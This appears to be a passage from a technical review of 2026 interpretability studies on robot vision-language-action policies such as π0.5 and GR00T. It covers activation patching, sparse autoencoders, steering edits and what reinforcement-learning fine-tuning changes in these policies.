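VLAs differ in how the action expert gets information from the backbone. According to *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the backbone and action expert in π0.5 have 18 layers each and share attention. At every layer, the action tokens attend to the backbone's tokens and to one another in a single operation. The backbone's tokens can't attend to the action tokens, so information flows only from the backbone to the action expert. GR00T, a family of VLAs from NVIDIA, uses cross-attention instead. In some layers the action tokens attend only to the backbone's output, and in the layers between they attend only to one another and to the body measurements.

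In π0.5, the words, images and planned movements share attention weights that add up to 1, so more weight on one leaves less for the others. In GR00T, the planned movements have their own layers. π0.5 also processes the body measurements together with the images and words, while GR00T takes them in at a different place.

Most of the VLAs that researchers have analysed learned by imitation. Studying them directly tests whether interpretability tools work on a network with several inputs, but it gives weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning produces. These policies never received a reward, so they can't have learned the wrong thing from an ambiguous one, but they can fail in similar ways by copying the wrong aspect of their demonstrations.

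### Replaying one task in the scene of another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran over 420,000 rollouts with six imitation-trained policies: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5, and ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions. They used four simulated benchmarks, and most of the results below come from LIBERO, in which a robot arm moves household objects.

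Their main experiment is activation patching over a whole episode. They recorded the policy's activations while it successfully performed task A. Then they put the robot in the scene for task B, told it to do task B, and replaced the policy's activations with the recorded ones at every time step. In π0.5, they did this at the last two layers of the action expert, for all 50 action tokens. If the activations represent a task such as "pick up the cup", the robot might look for the cup in the new scene. If they represent a movement, it should repeat the path from task A.

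To score the outcome, Grant and colleagues compared the direction of each movement $a_t$ with the recorded movement in task A and with what the robot does in task B when left alone:

$$
\Delta_t=\cos(a_t,a_t^A)-\cos(a_t,a_t^B).
$$

The cosine is 1 for two movements in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The override rate is the share of cases in which $\Delta_t$ is above 0.05, excluding near-ties between −0.05 and 0.05. For example, a case with cosines of 0.9 and 0.2 counts for task A, while a case with cosines of 0.52 and 0.50 is discarded as a near-tie.

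| Policy | Success at task B during injection | Override rate | Override rate with near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The injection nearly always stopped the robot from doing task B, but for policies other than π0.5, it is much less certain that the injection made the robot do task A. For X-VLA, 60% of the steps were near-ties. The rows in the last column are not fully comparable, because the X-VLA and GR00T figures use the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the policy's output. On that measure, GR00T hardly followed task A. ACT isn't in the table because the injection had no effect on it at the point where the researchers applied it.

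Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm, with a version of π0.5 that had learned seven tabletop tasks. They used two of the tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they injected the block-stacking activations but gave the toy instruction, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. When they injected the toy activations but gave the block-stacking instruction, the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task, and with random activations of the same size it did so once in 48 trials.

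They then moved the object 10–15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, closed its gripper and released at the recorded position. The gripper closed on nothing, or on the wrong block if another one was in the way. The researchers conclude that the injected activations encode a movement to fixed coordinates rather than an object, and they call this a coordinate-bound motor program.

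### How much of this follows from the edit itself?

For π0.5, the result is close to guaranteed. Between the last layer and the predicted velocity there is only a final normalisation and a projection, and neither receives the picture or the instruction. Once the researchers overwrite the last layer for every action token, nothing about scene B can affect the velocity. In the flow-matching example, the recorded velocities add 4 to the starting noise. If the new run starts from 0.5 instead of −1, it ends at 4.5 whatever is on the table. In general, the injected run produces

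$$
a^A+(\epsilon^B-\epsilon^A),
$$

which is the recorded movement plus a leftover difference in noise. Grant and colleagues give this formula in an appendix, and confirm that the output matches the recorded movement exactly if they also reuse the recorded noise. They did reuse it on the real arm. The arm was therefore carrying out its earlier commands again, and a replayed command goes to the old position even if the object has moved. The cheese vector had the same problem on the mouse's starting square, where subtracting it reproduced the network's output without cheese by arithmetic alone.

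Other checks fit this explanation. The override rate stayed at 54 out of 54 when the researchers cut π0.5's fine-tuning data to a tenth. The rate is a lenient measure. In one test it was still 87.0% after they shuffled the recorded steps, so a high rate doesn't mean that the robot reproduced the whole movement. A stricter measure compares the shapes of complete paths, and it put 87.0% of 338 injected episodes closer to task A.

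SmolVLA's low figure may also have a technical cause. Grant and colleagues attribute it to the way SmolVLA interleaves its two parts, but in this policy they could replace only what one component of each layer adds to the running state, and the rest of that state passed through unchanged. The 52.1% also averages two results, 78.6% for injections into the action expert and 25.6% for injections into the backbone.

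The last layers of π0.5 evidently hold a complete movement. Any policy, however well it recognises objects, has to turn them into coordinates before it can move. When the UR10e received the normal instruction without injection, it reached for the displaced object in its new position, so it was able to use the image to adjust.

The better evidence that π0.5 depends on memorised positions is behavioural. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that shifts the objects, on which π0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38%. In their own tests, π0.5 failed on all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive run, but succeeded on 23 and 20 layouts in the neighbouring runs of 25. They also found that changing the object named in the instruction had no significant effect on where the hand ended up.

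The resampling experiment on the maze agent has the same form but was more informative. Mini and colleagues copied only eleven of 128 channels, in the middle of the network, so the agent still had information about the walls of its own maze and had to combine it with the copied cheese location. A comparable test on a robot would replace only part of the information, early enough for the policy to combine the replacement with the camera images.

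Grant and colleagues ran a test much closer to this on the backbone. In a scene where several tasks were possible, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. π0.5 then completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 under the true instruction. When they kept the filler but overwrote the activations at its positions in an early layer with averages recorded under the true instruction, success rose to 137 of 150. The same edit raised SmolVLA's successes from 0 to 44 out of 50. The rest of the network still had to find the object and plan the movement. Because the edit only supplied a goal where there was none, the test doesn't show whether such an edit could override a competing instruction.

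### The instruction gets in, but the scene often decides

Grant and colleagues gave the policies an empty instruction to test whether they need the instruction, as one might expect if the backbone carries it. In LIBERO's Object tasks, what to do is largely clear from the scene, but in the Goal tasks, ten different tasks share one scene.

| Policy | Object, correct instruction | Object, empty | Goal, correct instruction | Goal, empty |
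|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | – | – |

Without an instruction, all of these policies except SmolVLA do much better when the scene makes the task clear. OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs an instruction. GR00T still completed the original Object task half the time when the instruction named the wrong object. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 episodes (96.7%).

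Information about the instruction does reach the network. A linear probe on late layers identified the type of instruction a policy had received, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. These types differ in obvious ways, including length, so the probe doesn't show that the policies represent the meaning of "don't". An empty instruction may also cause failures because it is an unusual input. SmolVLA failed all 500 Object episodes without an instruction, and it also failed when given a single word or an irrelevant sentence. But a different version of SmolVLA, trained for MetaWorld, succeeded on that benchmark's easy tasks 82% of the time without an instruction and 85% with one.

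Imitation gives the network little reason to read an instruction that it can guess. *APT* (2026) contains a short proof of this. Let $v$ be the picture, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the movement. The amount that the instruction adds to predicting the movement, once the picture is known, is

$$
I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\le H(\ell\mid v),
$$

where $H(\ell\mid v)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the picture. If every scene in the training data comes with one instruction, that uncertainty is zero, and a policy that ignores language can imitate the demonstrations just as well. If ten instructions are equally likely in the same scene, the uncertainty is ln 10, or about 2.3, so reading the instruction can pay off. This matches the contrast between the Object and Goal tasks.

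The effect can be large. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA given no instructions in training or testing succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same design with instructions.

Training data can't be the whole explanation, because designs trained on the same data differ in how much they rely on such shortcuts. Using tests that block attention between chosen tokens, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that visual cues pull the action tokens towards the cued task in early layers. Later layers bring the action tokens back in line with the instruction in some VLAs but not in others.

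### Why a good reconstruction can stop a robot

Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 SAEs on these policies. To check an SAE, they replaced the policy's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the robot act. They compared a version that encoded each action token separately with one that encoded the average of the action tokens and wrote the same reconstruction back to every position.

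On π0.5, the success rate was 89.9% without an SAE, 81.3% with the separate codes and 3.3% with the averaged code. Yet the averaged SAE reproduced over 95% of the variance in its training target, which is an excellent score by the usual measure.

But that target was the average over the 50 tokens, which leaves out how they differ. Suppose one direction in the activations controls the gripper and has the value −1 (open) for the first 25 tokens and +1 (closed) for the last 25. The average is 0. Even if an SAE reconstructs this 0 perfectly, writing it to all 50 positions gives the gripper no clear command to open or close. According to Grant and colleagues, averaging removes the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

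A third type of SAE failed in a related way. It was trained to give neighbouring time steps similar codes, and the codes became almost identical. On all five VLAs, success was lower than with the separate codes, although reconstruction was still good on most of them.

The comparison between averaged and separate codes came out differently for different policies:

| Policy | No SAE | Separate code for each token | One averaged code |
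|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

Grant and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the architecture, but their additional checks make this less clear. In one test each on X-VLA and GR00T, replacing the activations with the averaged reconstruction gave success rates of 3.3% and 2.0%, while adding the SAE's changes to the original activations gave 100% and 82%. Some of the apparent difference between architectures may therefore come from how the reconstruction was put back. They didn't try adding the changes on π0.5 with an averaged code. With full replacement, however, separate codes did better than the averaged code in all 16 further comparisons on π0.5, succeeding in 314 of 480 episodes compared with 13 of 480.

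The form of the output also matters. The original OpenVLA sorts each number in a movement into one of 256 bins and outputs the bins one after another. SAEs reconstructed its activations fairly well, but inserting one at any layer except the last reduced the success rate to 0%. A small error is enough to select the wrong bin, and each wrong bin affects the ones chosen after it.

### Which words change the movement

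An empty instruction removes everything at once. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, made smaller changes to find out which words matter and where in the action expert they have their effect. They used π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later GR00T model, with 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations, and corrupted the instructions in five ways:

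- replacing a noun or verb with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that isn't in the scene
- deleting the whole instruction

The exact method is activation patching, which here means restoring one layer's activations from the run with the original instruction and measuring how much the error in the predicted velocity changes. Each restored component needs another run, so 18 layers and 50 action tokens would take 900 runs for a single moment.

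Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. It takes one run with each instruction plus one backward pass, which computes how the error $M$ responds to tiny changes in every activation:

$$
\text{estimated effect}=(h^{\text{clean}}-h^{\text{corrupt}})^\top\,\nabla_h M .
$$

This estimate multiplies each change by the slope at the starting point, so it assumes that the slope is constant. If $M=h^2$ and the activation $h$ goes from 0 to 1, the real effect is 1, but the estimate is 0 because the slope at 0 is 0.

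By this estimate, reversed directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had a much smaller effect. In GR00T, the effect was about the same as that of using a synonym, which suggests that the model's processing depends little on whether the named object is there. GR00T was otherwise more sensitive to nouns and π0.5 to verbs. The effects in GR00T also rose and fell regularly across layers. Its action expert attends to the words only in every fourth layer, which could explain the pattern, but Wulff and Cangelosi treat this as a hypothesis because the two models differ in so many ways.

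They then checked the estimates against real activation patching in selected layers. The two agreed closely for GR00T, with a correlation of 0.946, but the correlation for π0.5 was 0.089, which is no better than chance. In several of π0.5's layers, the estimated effect of a reversed direction was close to zero or slightly positive, while the real effect was large and negative. The map of where π0.5 processes each type of word is therefore unreliable where it relies only on the estimates, although real patching also found strong effects in early layers. Checking the estimates only on GR00T would not have revealed this problem.

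Reversed directions also showed that a small change in a network's activations can have a large effect on its output. They barely altered GR00T's activations, as measured by an index of overall similarity, yet they had some of the largest estimated effects on its output. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that "left" and "right" have very similar representations because they appear in similar contexts.

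These findings are compatible with the empty-instruction results, because a word can change the predicted movement without changing whether the robot succeeds. But Wulff and Cangelosi always measured the error against the original demonstration. If "left" becomes "right" and the error grows, the policy may have correctly predicted a movement to the right or may just have made a worse prediction. They didn't let the robot act on the changed instructions, which would have shown which of these happened.

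### When each input matters

Measurements at single moments can also miss how the importance of an input changes during a task. Kim and Park (2026) studied this in *IMPACT-VLA*, using OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks. They divided one successful episode of each task into three to six phases, starting a new phase wherever the arm's movement changed noticeably. In any phase, they could withhold any of the four inputs (the fixed camera, the wrist camera, the body measurements and the instruction) by substituting an average image, an average body position or an empty instruction. The robot continued from wherever it ended up, so an early mistake could affect everything that followed.

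An input may only be useful in combination with another, so removing one at a time can be misleading. Kim and Park therefore used Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over different orders of restoring the inputs. Suppose the robot succeeds 0% of the time with neither of two inputs, 20% with only the wrist camera early on, 0% with only the body measurements later, and 80% with both. The wrist camera adds 20 percentage points if restored first and 80 if restored second, so its value is 50. The body measurements add 0 if restored first and 60 if restored second, so their value is 30. The two values add up to the full 80. Four inputs in several phases can be restored in far too many orders to try them all, so the researchers sampled 128 orders per task.

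The most important input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In LIBERO's Spatial tasks, where the position of an object relative to others matters, the wrist camera contributed most at the beginning and the body measurements later. In the Object tasks, the fixed camera became more important towards the end. In the Goal tasks, the instruction mattered mainly at the start, followed by the wrist camera and the body measurements. The Goal result fits the argument in *APT* that ten tasks are possible at the start, but once the arm is moving towards a particular object, the task can be identified from the arm's position and the picture.

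To check the rankings, Kim and Park withheld the highest-ranked inputs and let the robot try again. Their method scored 0.810 on a combined measure of the resulting loss of success. Ranking inputs by removing each one on its own scored 0.780, a difference within the margin of error. Ranking them by how much they changed the next movement scored 0.670, and a random ranking scored 0.278. Kim and Park's method was better at finding small sets of inputs that are enough for some success, but all methods scored poorly on that test.

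Kim and Park also looked at pairs of inputs in different phases. In pairs that seemed to overlap in what they provide, the later input contributed 3.3 times as much when the earlier one was missing. They selected those pairs for showing this kind of dependence, so the number is less impressive than it sounds. More surprisingly, the robot often succeeded without returning to its original path. A later input can therefore make up for a missing earlier one through a different movement, which comparing paths alone would count as a failure to recover.

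These results come from one simulated policy and one reference episode per task. An average image is also unlike anything the policy normally sees. Kim and Park repeated the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy images and got similar rankings, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82.

### What reinforcement learning changes in a VLA

Some developers now fine-tune imitation-trained VLAs by reinforcement learning, which makes it possible to ask whether this changes how the inputs combine. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, compared the weights of π0.5 and several GR00T models before and after such training. Much of the change was in a small component that tells the action expert how far it has got in turning noise into a movement. In π0.5, this component adjusts the activations $h$ before each attention or feed-forward block:

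$$
z=(1+s_\tau)\odot\operatorname{norm}(h)+b_\tau .
$$

The scale $s_\tau$ and the shift $b_\tau$ depend only on the step $\tau$, so they are the same for every picture, instruction and arm position.

To find out how much this component matters, Oh and colleagues took the fine-tuned policies and reset either this component or the attention and feed-forward weights to their old values:

| Success rate | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Only the step component keeps its new weights | Only attention and feed-forward keep theirs |
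|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2% | 89.1% | 87.5% | 49.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4% | 90.3% | 61.3% | 57.9% |

For π0.5, most of the improvement came from adjustments that don't depend on the input. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly tuned how the policy generates movements and preserved most of what the policy had learned about pictures and words. If so, findings from imitation-trained VLAs may largely carry over to their fine-tuned versions. GR00T N1.5 is an exception, because neither set of weights was enough by itself.

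The changes to this component were also unusually simple, with a few directions accounting for nearly all of them. Reward isn't the cause, since Oh and colleagues found the same result after imitation training that used only the few values of $\tau$ that occur when the robot acts.

A fixed adjustment can still alter what later layers attend to. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of π0.5's action expert at a time and froze the rest of the VLA. Fine-tuning a single late layer worked about as well as fine-tuning all of them. On three real tasks, including cutting open a taped box, the policy with one fine-tuned layer succeeded in all 30 trials of each task, while the policy trained only by imitation averaged 53%. The VLA's own weights were still trained by imitation, to reproduce movements the robot had tried, while two separate networks used the reward to steer the robot towards better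 movements.

Jia and colleagues measured attention on only one simulated task. After fine-tuning, the action tokens attended less to the instruction and more to one another, even in later layers that had stayed frozen. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) report a different shift in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, which covers image-and-text agents rather than robot policies. Reinforcement learning made those agents attend more to the image, but probe results from the part that first processes the image hardly changed. Adding a fixed bias toward image tokens to the untrained model reproduced part of the improvement in answering questions about the scene. Jia and colleagues ran no equivalent test, such as giving π0.5 a different instruction in the same scene, so it is unclear whether the drop in attention to the instruction made the robot less responsive to it.

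## Can robot policies be steered as the maze agent was?

Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse walk past the cheese, but it still found its way through the maze. Several groups have tried comparable edits on VLAs to change how the robot moves, which object it picks, or whether it completes the task. Control over one doesn't imply control over the others. For example, an edit may make a robot lift a cup higher without affecting which cup it picks. The policies below learned mainly by imitation.

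### Speed and height

The mouse's steering vectors came from pairs of nearly identical mazes, and such pairs are hard to set up for a robot. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoided the need for them by using the vocabulary that a VLA's backbone inherits from its training on text. Each feed-forward block in the backbone computes

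$$
\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i,
$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to a token's running state. The model's final step converts a running state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The researchers applied that step to each $w_i$ on its own and listed the highest-scoring words. For one neuron in π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs movements as tokens, the list included "slow", "slowest" and "calm". They then grouped neurons with related words and clamped them, which means holding $f_i$ at a fixed value whatever the robot sees.

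In simulation, Häon and colleagues clamped 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA during ten long household tasks. The robot's hand moved 27.7% further on average with "fast" neurons clamped than with "slow" ones, though the difference ranged from almost nothing to more than double across settings. Because this compares two edits, it doesn't show how far either one departs from the unedited policy. They also don't report how often the edited robot completed its tasks.

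The experiment on a real UR5 arm had better controls. It used π0-FAST, fine-tuned on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket. Some demonstrations followed a low path and others a higher one, but all had the same instruction. Clamping six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths. Clamping six random neurons had little effect, and adding the word "low" to the instruction had less effect than clamping the "low" neurons. However, clamping the "high" neurons hardly changed anything.

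The results for speed were similarly lopsided, with an effect for "slow" but not for "fast". The speed test was also weaker, because the researchers computed every edited version's movements at each step but carried out only the unedited policy's. The "slow" edit therefore changed the computed commands but never controlled the arm.

### Correcting only when necessary

Clamping applies the same edit at every moment, even when the robot is already doing what the user wants. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, first take a reading from the network and edit it only if the reading is outside an allowed range. The reading comes from a linear probe, which they call an observer. It predicts a property of the robot's behaviour from a layer's activations $x$, averaged over all tokens. If the prediction $\hat\xi$ is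 above the maximum, a controller adds the smallest vector $u$ that brings it back to the limit:

$$
\hat\xi=W^\top x+b,\qquad u=(\xi_{\max}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\|W\|_2^2}.
$$

Suppose there are two activations, $x=(4,3)$, with $W=(1,2)$ and $b=0$. The reading is $4+6=10$. If the maximum allowed reading is 5, adding $u=(-1,-2)$ changes the activations to $(3,1)$, which give a reading of exactly 5. This guarantees the reading but not the behaviour, so the researchers had to let the robot act to see how it behaved.

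They first required π0.5, in simulation, to carry objects at a height of either at most 10 centimetres or at least 20 centimetres. The controller satisfied each limit much more often than the unedited policy did, and task success remained high. Clamping neurons by Häon and colleagues' method satisfied the 10-centimetre maximum in about 74% of rollouts and the 20-centimetre minimum in none. The UR5 arm showed the same imbalance. Häon and colleagues had suggested that the model may already treat its normal path as high, but in this simulation the robot clearly had room to go higher.

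Simply clipping the commanded movements also worked well, so there is little reason to edit activations just to limit height. Buurmeijer and colleagues next tested whether they could control how a robot holds a mug or which object it picks, where clipping is less useful. The table shows how often π0.5 behaved as intended, in 100 simulated rollouts for the bottle and 50 on a real arm for each of the other tasks.

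| Desired behaviour | Unedited | Changed instruction | Clamped neurons | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are large effects, and on the real arm the robot still grasped an object every time. But the researchers did not test whether it could then complete the blender or oven task, and they report no comparison with random directions. This comparison matters most in the last two rows, where the unedited policy chose each object about half the time and a small disturbance might have been enough to change its choice. The mug result is more convincing in this respect because the unedited policy strongly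 preferred the rim.

Another open question is what the edit changes. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained each observer on rollouts of the unedited policy doing the same task. An observer that predicts "banana" might respond to the fruit, its place on the table, or the direction the arm is about to move. Swapping the objects' positions or repeating the test in another kitchen would help distinguish these possibilities.

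### Changing which object the robot looks for

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports a test of object choice with balanced positions. A real robot arm running π0.5 received the instruction "Approach the chips" with red and yellow chips in front of it. The researchers clamped six neurons associated with words for one of the colours. Over 10 rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those from clamping random neurons, while naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect. The success of clamping neurons with the glass bowl therefore doesn't seem to extend to objects in general.

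*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is treating every concept as a single direction. For example, two numbers, $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, describe the position of a hand moving around a circle. Adding 1 along the second direction moves the point (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is not on the circle. An edit has to change both numbers to reach (0, 1). An SAE tends to cover such a curve with several features, each active on a different stretch, and nothing in the SAE shows that these features belong together.

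A block-sparse featurizer gives each feature several numbers instead of one. It reconstructs an activation as

$$
\hat x=\sum_g z_g D_g,\qquad z_g\in\mathbb{R}^3,
$$

where $D_g$ contains three directions that belong to feature $g$. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block shows which variant is present, such as where on the circle the hand is. For each activation, the featurizer keeps about 21 blocks and sets the rest to zero. The researchers compared it with SAEs that kept about 63 single-number features, so both had the same total budget. They trained both on about 50 million activations per layer.

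They then tested whether a few of these features could redirect MolmoAct2, a VLA, from the object in its instruction to another object at the opposite end of the table. Patching in activations from a run with the other object as the target did redirect it. The researchers searched for a small set of features that reproduced at least 75% of the patching effect, and tested the set on a new combination of scene and instruction. They measured the effect on the first planned movement.

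| Where the edit takes place | Blocks needed | Effect reproduced | SAE features needed | Effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image tokens that cover the table | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The token that supplies the movement | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The advantage of blocks is small here, and the SAE did better on the image tokens. Counting blocks also makes the edits look smaller than they are, because each block contains three numbers. Editing 2.15 blocks changes about 6.5 numbers, compared with 3.5 for the SAE.

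The difference was larger when the robot carried out a whole task. The researchers told it to put one object in a basket and edited the object's name so that it would pick another. They had chosen the features in simpler scenes with a shorter instruction, and they moved the objects and the basket for every trial. With blocks, the robot went for the intended object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 56. With SAE features, the counts were 53 and 45. This is the best evidence so far that an edit to a robot's choice of object can work in scenes other than those used to find it. The researchers report no random edits, but a random disturbance would be unlikely to make the robot put one particular object in a basket in 56 of 60 trials.

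In practice, a user could get the same result by typing the other object's name, so the experiment is more interesting as a test of what the edit changes. In the maze, nobody could tell whether an edit had changed the mouse's goal or its belief about where the cheese was. In MolmoAct2, the two can be partly separated, because editing the name changes what the robot looks for, while editing the image tokens changes where the objects appear to be. Only the name edit was run through a complete task, and the image edit would need to follow the objects as they move across the picture.

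### Finding features from events

The vocabulary method does not work on the action expert in π0.5, because it outputs continuous movements and there are no words to look up for its features. Changes in its output are also hard to interpret, since a slightly different movement could be noise or the beginning of a failed grasp. Researchers can instead check when a feature is active during a task and what happens when they edit it.

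In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) inspected recordings and labelled 30 features by hand. They then trained a classifier to separate general features from memorized ones, which respond mainly to one episode or scene. It classified 98.4% of features as memorized in one backbone layer of the π0.5 version trained on LIBERO, and 94.9% in the version trained on DROID, a more varied collection of real demonstrations.

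One of the general features was active when the hand was above an object, just before a grasp. Adding its direction to the activations made the robot hover over the object without picking it up. Another feature was active while the robot carried something, and adding its direction made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. In one task, it pushed the basket out of the way. Each edit had the same effect in three tasks, so the effects weren't specific to one scene. But Swann and colleagues give no success counts or comparison with random edits, and both edits prevented the robot from completing its task. They also found that editing many features with clear activity patterns had little or no predictable effect.

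The researchers behind *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* replaced the manual search with an automatic one:

1. An algorithm finds key moments in each rollout. It picks the fewest points on the hand's path such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. This gives about four to seven moments per rollout.
2. A second algorithm groups moments from different rollouts of the same task by camera image, hand position, gripper state and progress. A group that appears in at least half of the rollouts counts as an event, such as a grasp or a release.
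3. Each SAE feature gets a score for how well its activation around an event matches a brief peak, a step up or a step down. A feature that stays at 5 throughout scores zero, while one that jumps from 2 to 5 as the gripper closes gets a positive score.
4. The researchers set the top features to zero, one at a time, and let the robot act.

This method can miss events that don't affect the hand's path, such as an object slipping. The table compares the features the method found with the most active features and with random ones.

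| Success rate after zeroing one feature | No edit | Changes at events | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, last layer | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

OpenVLA was the only model in which the event scores picked out clearly more influential features than a ranking by activity did. Removing any single feature from the backbone of π0.5 made little difference, but the robot stopped working when almost any prominent feature was removed from the action expert, whether or not that feature was related to events.

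The size of the edit may partly explain this, because zeroing a very active feature changes the activations more than zeroing a less active one. The researchers therefore ran a milder test with edits of equal size. In the action expert, weakening the chosen SAE feature reduced success from 99.0% to 77.0%. An equally large edit along a direction from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduced it to 79.5%, and one along a random direction to 89.0%. In OpenVLA, none of these edits had a clear effect. SAE features thus influence the action expert more than random directions do, but barely more than directions from a much simpler method.

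The features were also less specific to one task than their link to an event suggests. When the researchers suppressed features chosen from events in one task, success fell about as much in a different task as in the original. In the action expert, it fell by 24.0 percentage points in the original task and 26.9 in the other. These features probably contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

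### Steering towards success

It is much easier to make a robot fail than to make it succeed. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* describes a method for the harder problem. It uses a few successful and failed rollouts of a task to find a subspace of the activations that matters for success, and then steers the policy with it. The main tool is a conceptor, which in its standard form is the matrix

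$$
C=R\,(R+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1},
$$

where $R$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over a set of activations and $\alpha$ controls how permissive the filter is. If the activations have an average squared size of $s$ along one of the main directions of $R$, the conceptor multiplies them by $s/(s+\alpha^{-2})$. With $\alpha=1$, it keeps 90% of a direction with $s=9$ but only 9% of one with $s=0.1$. Unlike a steering vector, it can favour a whole set of directions at once.

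Successful rollouts may have something irrelevant in common. If the robot mostly succeeds when the cup is on the left, the subspace may partly encode "cup on the left", and steering towards it won't help with a cup on the right. A good test would therefore use object positions absent from the example rollouts and compare steering with this subspace to steering with a random one of the same size.

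### Does the policy normally use these directions?

An edit can change what a robot does even if the policy doesn't normally control that behaviour through the edited direction. The same problem arose with the offsets that redirected the Heist agent, and it is the main objection to treating steering as evidence of understanding.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* multiplied single features in the action expert by 1.5 and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. A feature picked at random as a control raised the bowl by an extra 6.1 centimetres, and all 30 trials succeeded. A feature from the paper's rankings added 7.2 centimetres in another task, with 20 successes out of 20. The rankings were therefore not needed to find a feature that affects lifting.

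In a follow-up with new starting positions, multiplying a feature chosen for its event score by 1.5 added only 0.9 centimetres to the lift, and doubling it added even less. Amplifying another feature raised a milk carton no more than amplifying a random one did. The researchers then gave the robot an unrelated instruction to test whether amplifying the bowl feature would still make it lift the bowl. The unedited policy put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts despite the new instruction, which fits its tendency to respond to the scene. Amplifying the feature did not increase the lift, so it could adjust a movement already under way but did not produce that movement.

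If the aim is control, Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller is useful as long as it reliably makes the robot hold a mug by the handle, whatever the policy normally does. But such an edit may stop working in a new situation for reasons nobody can foresee, and it does little to help predict how the robot behaves without it.

Researchers can also answer the objection by keeping edits close to normal activity. The name edit in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* sets a few features to the values they have when the instruction names the other object. The policy produces each of these values without intervention, although their combination with the remaining activations may be new. This edit is therefore more likely than multiplying a vector by ten to work through the policy's usual process for linking a word to an object.

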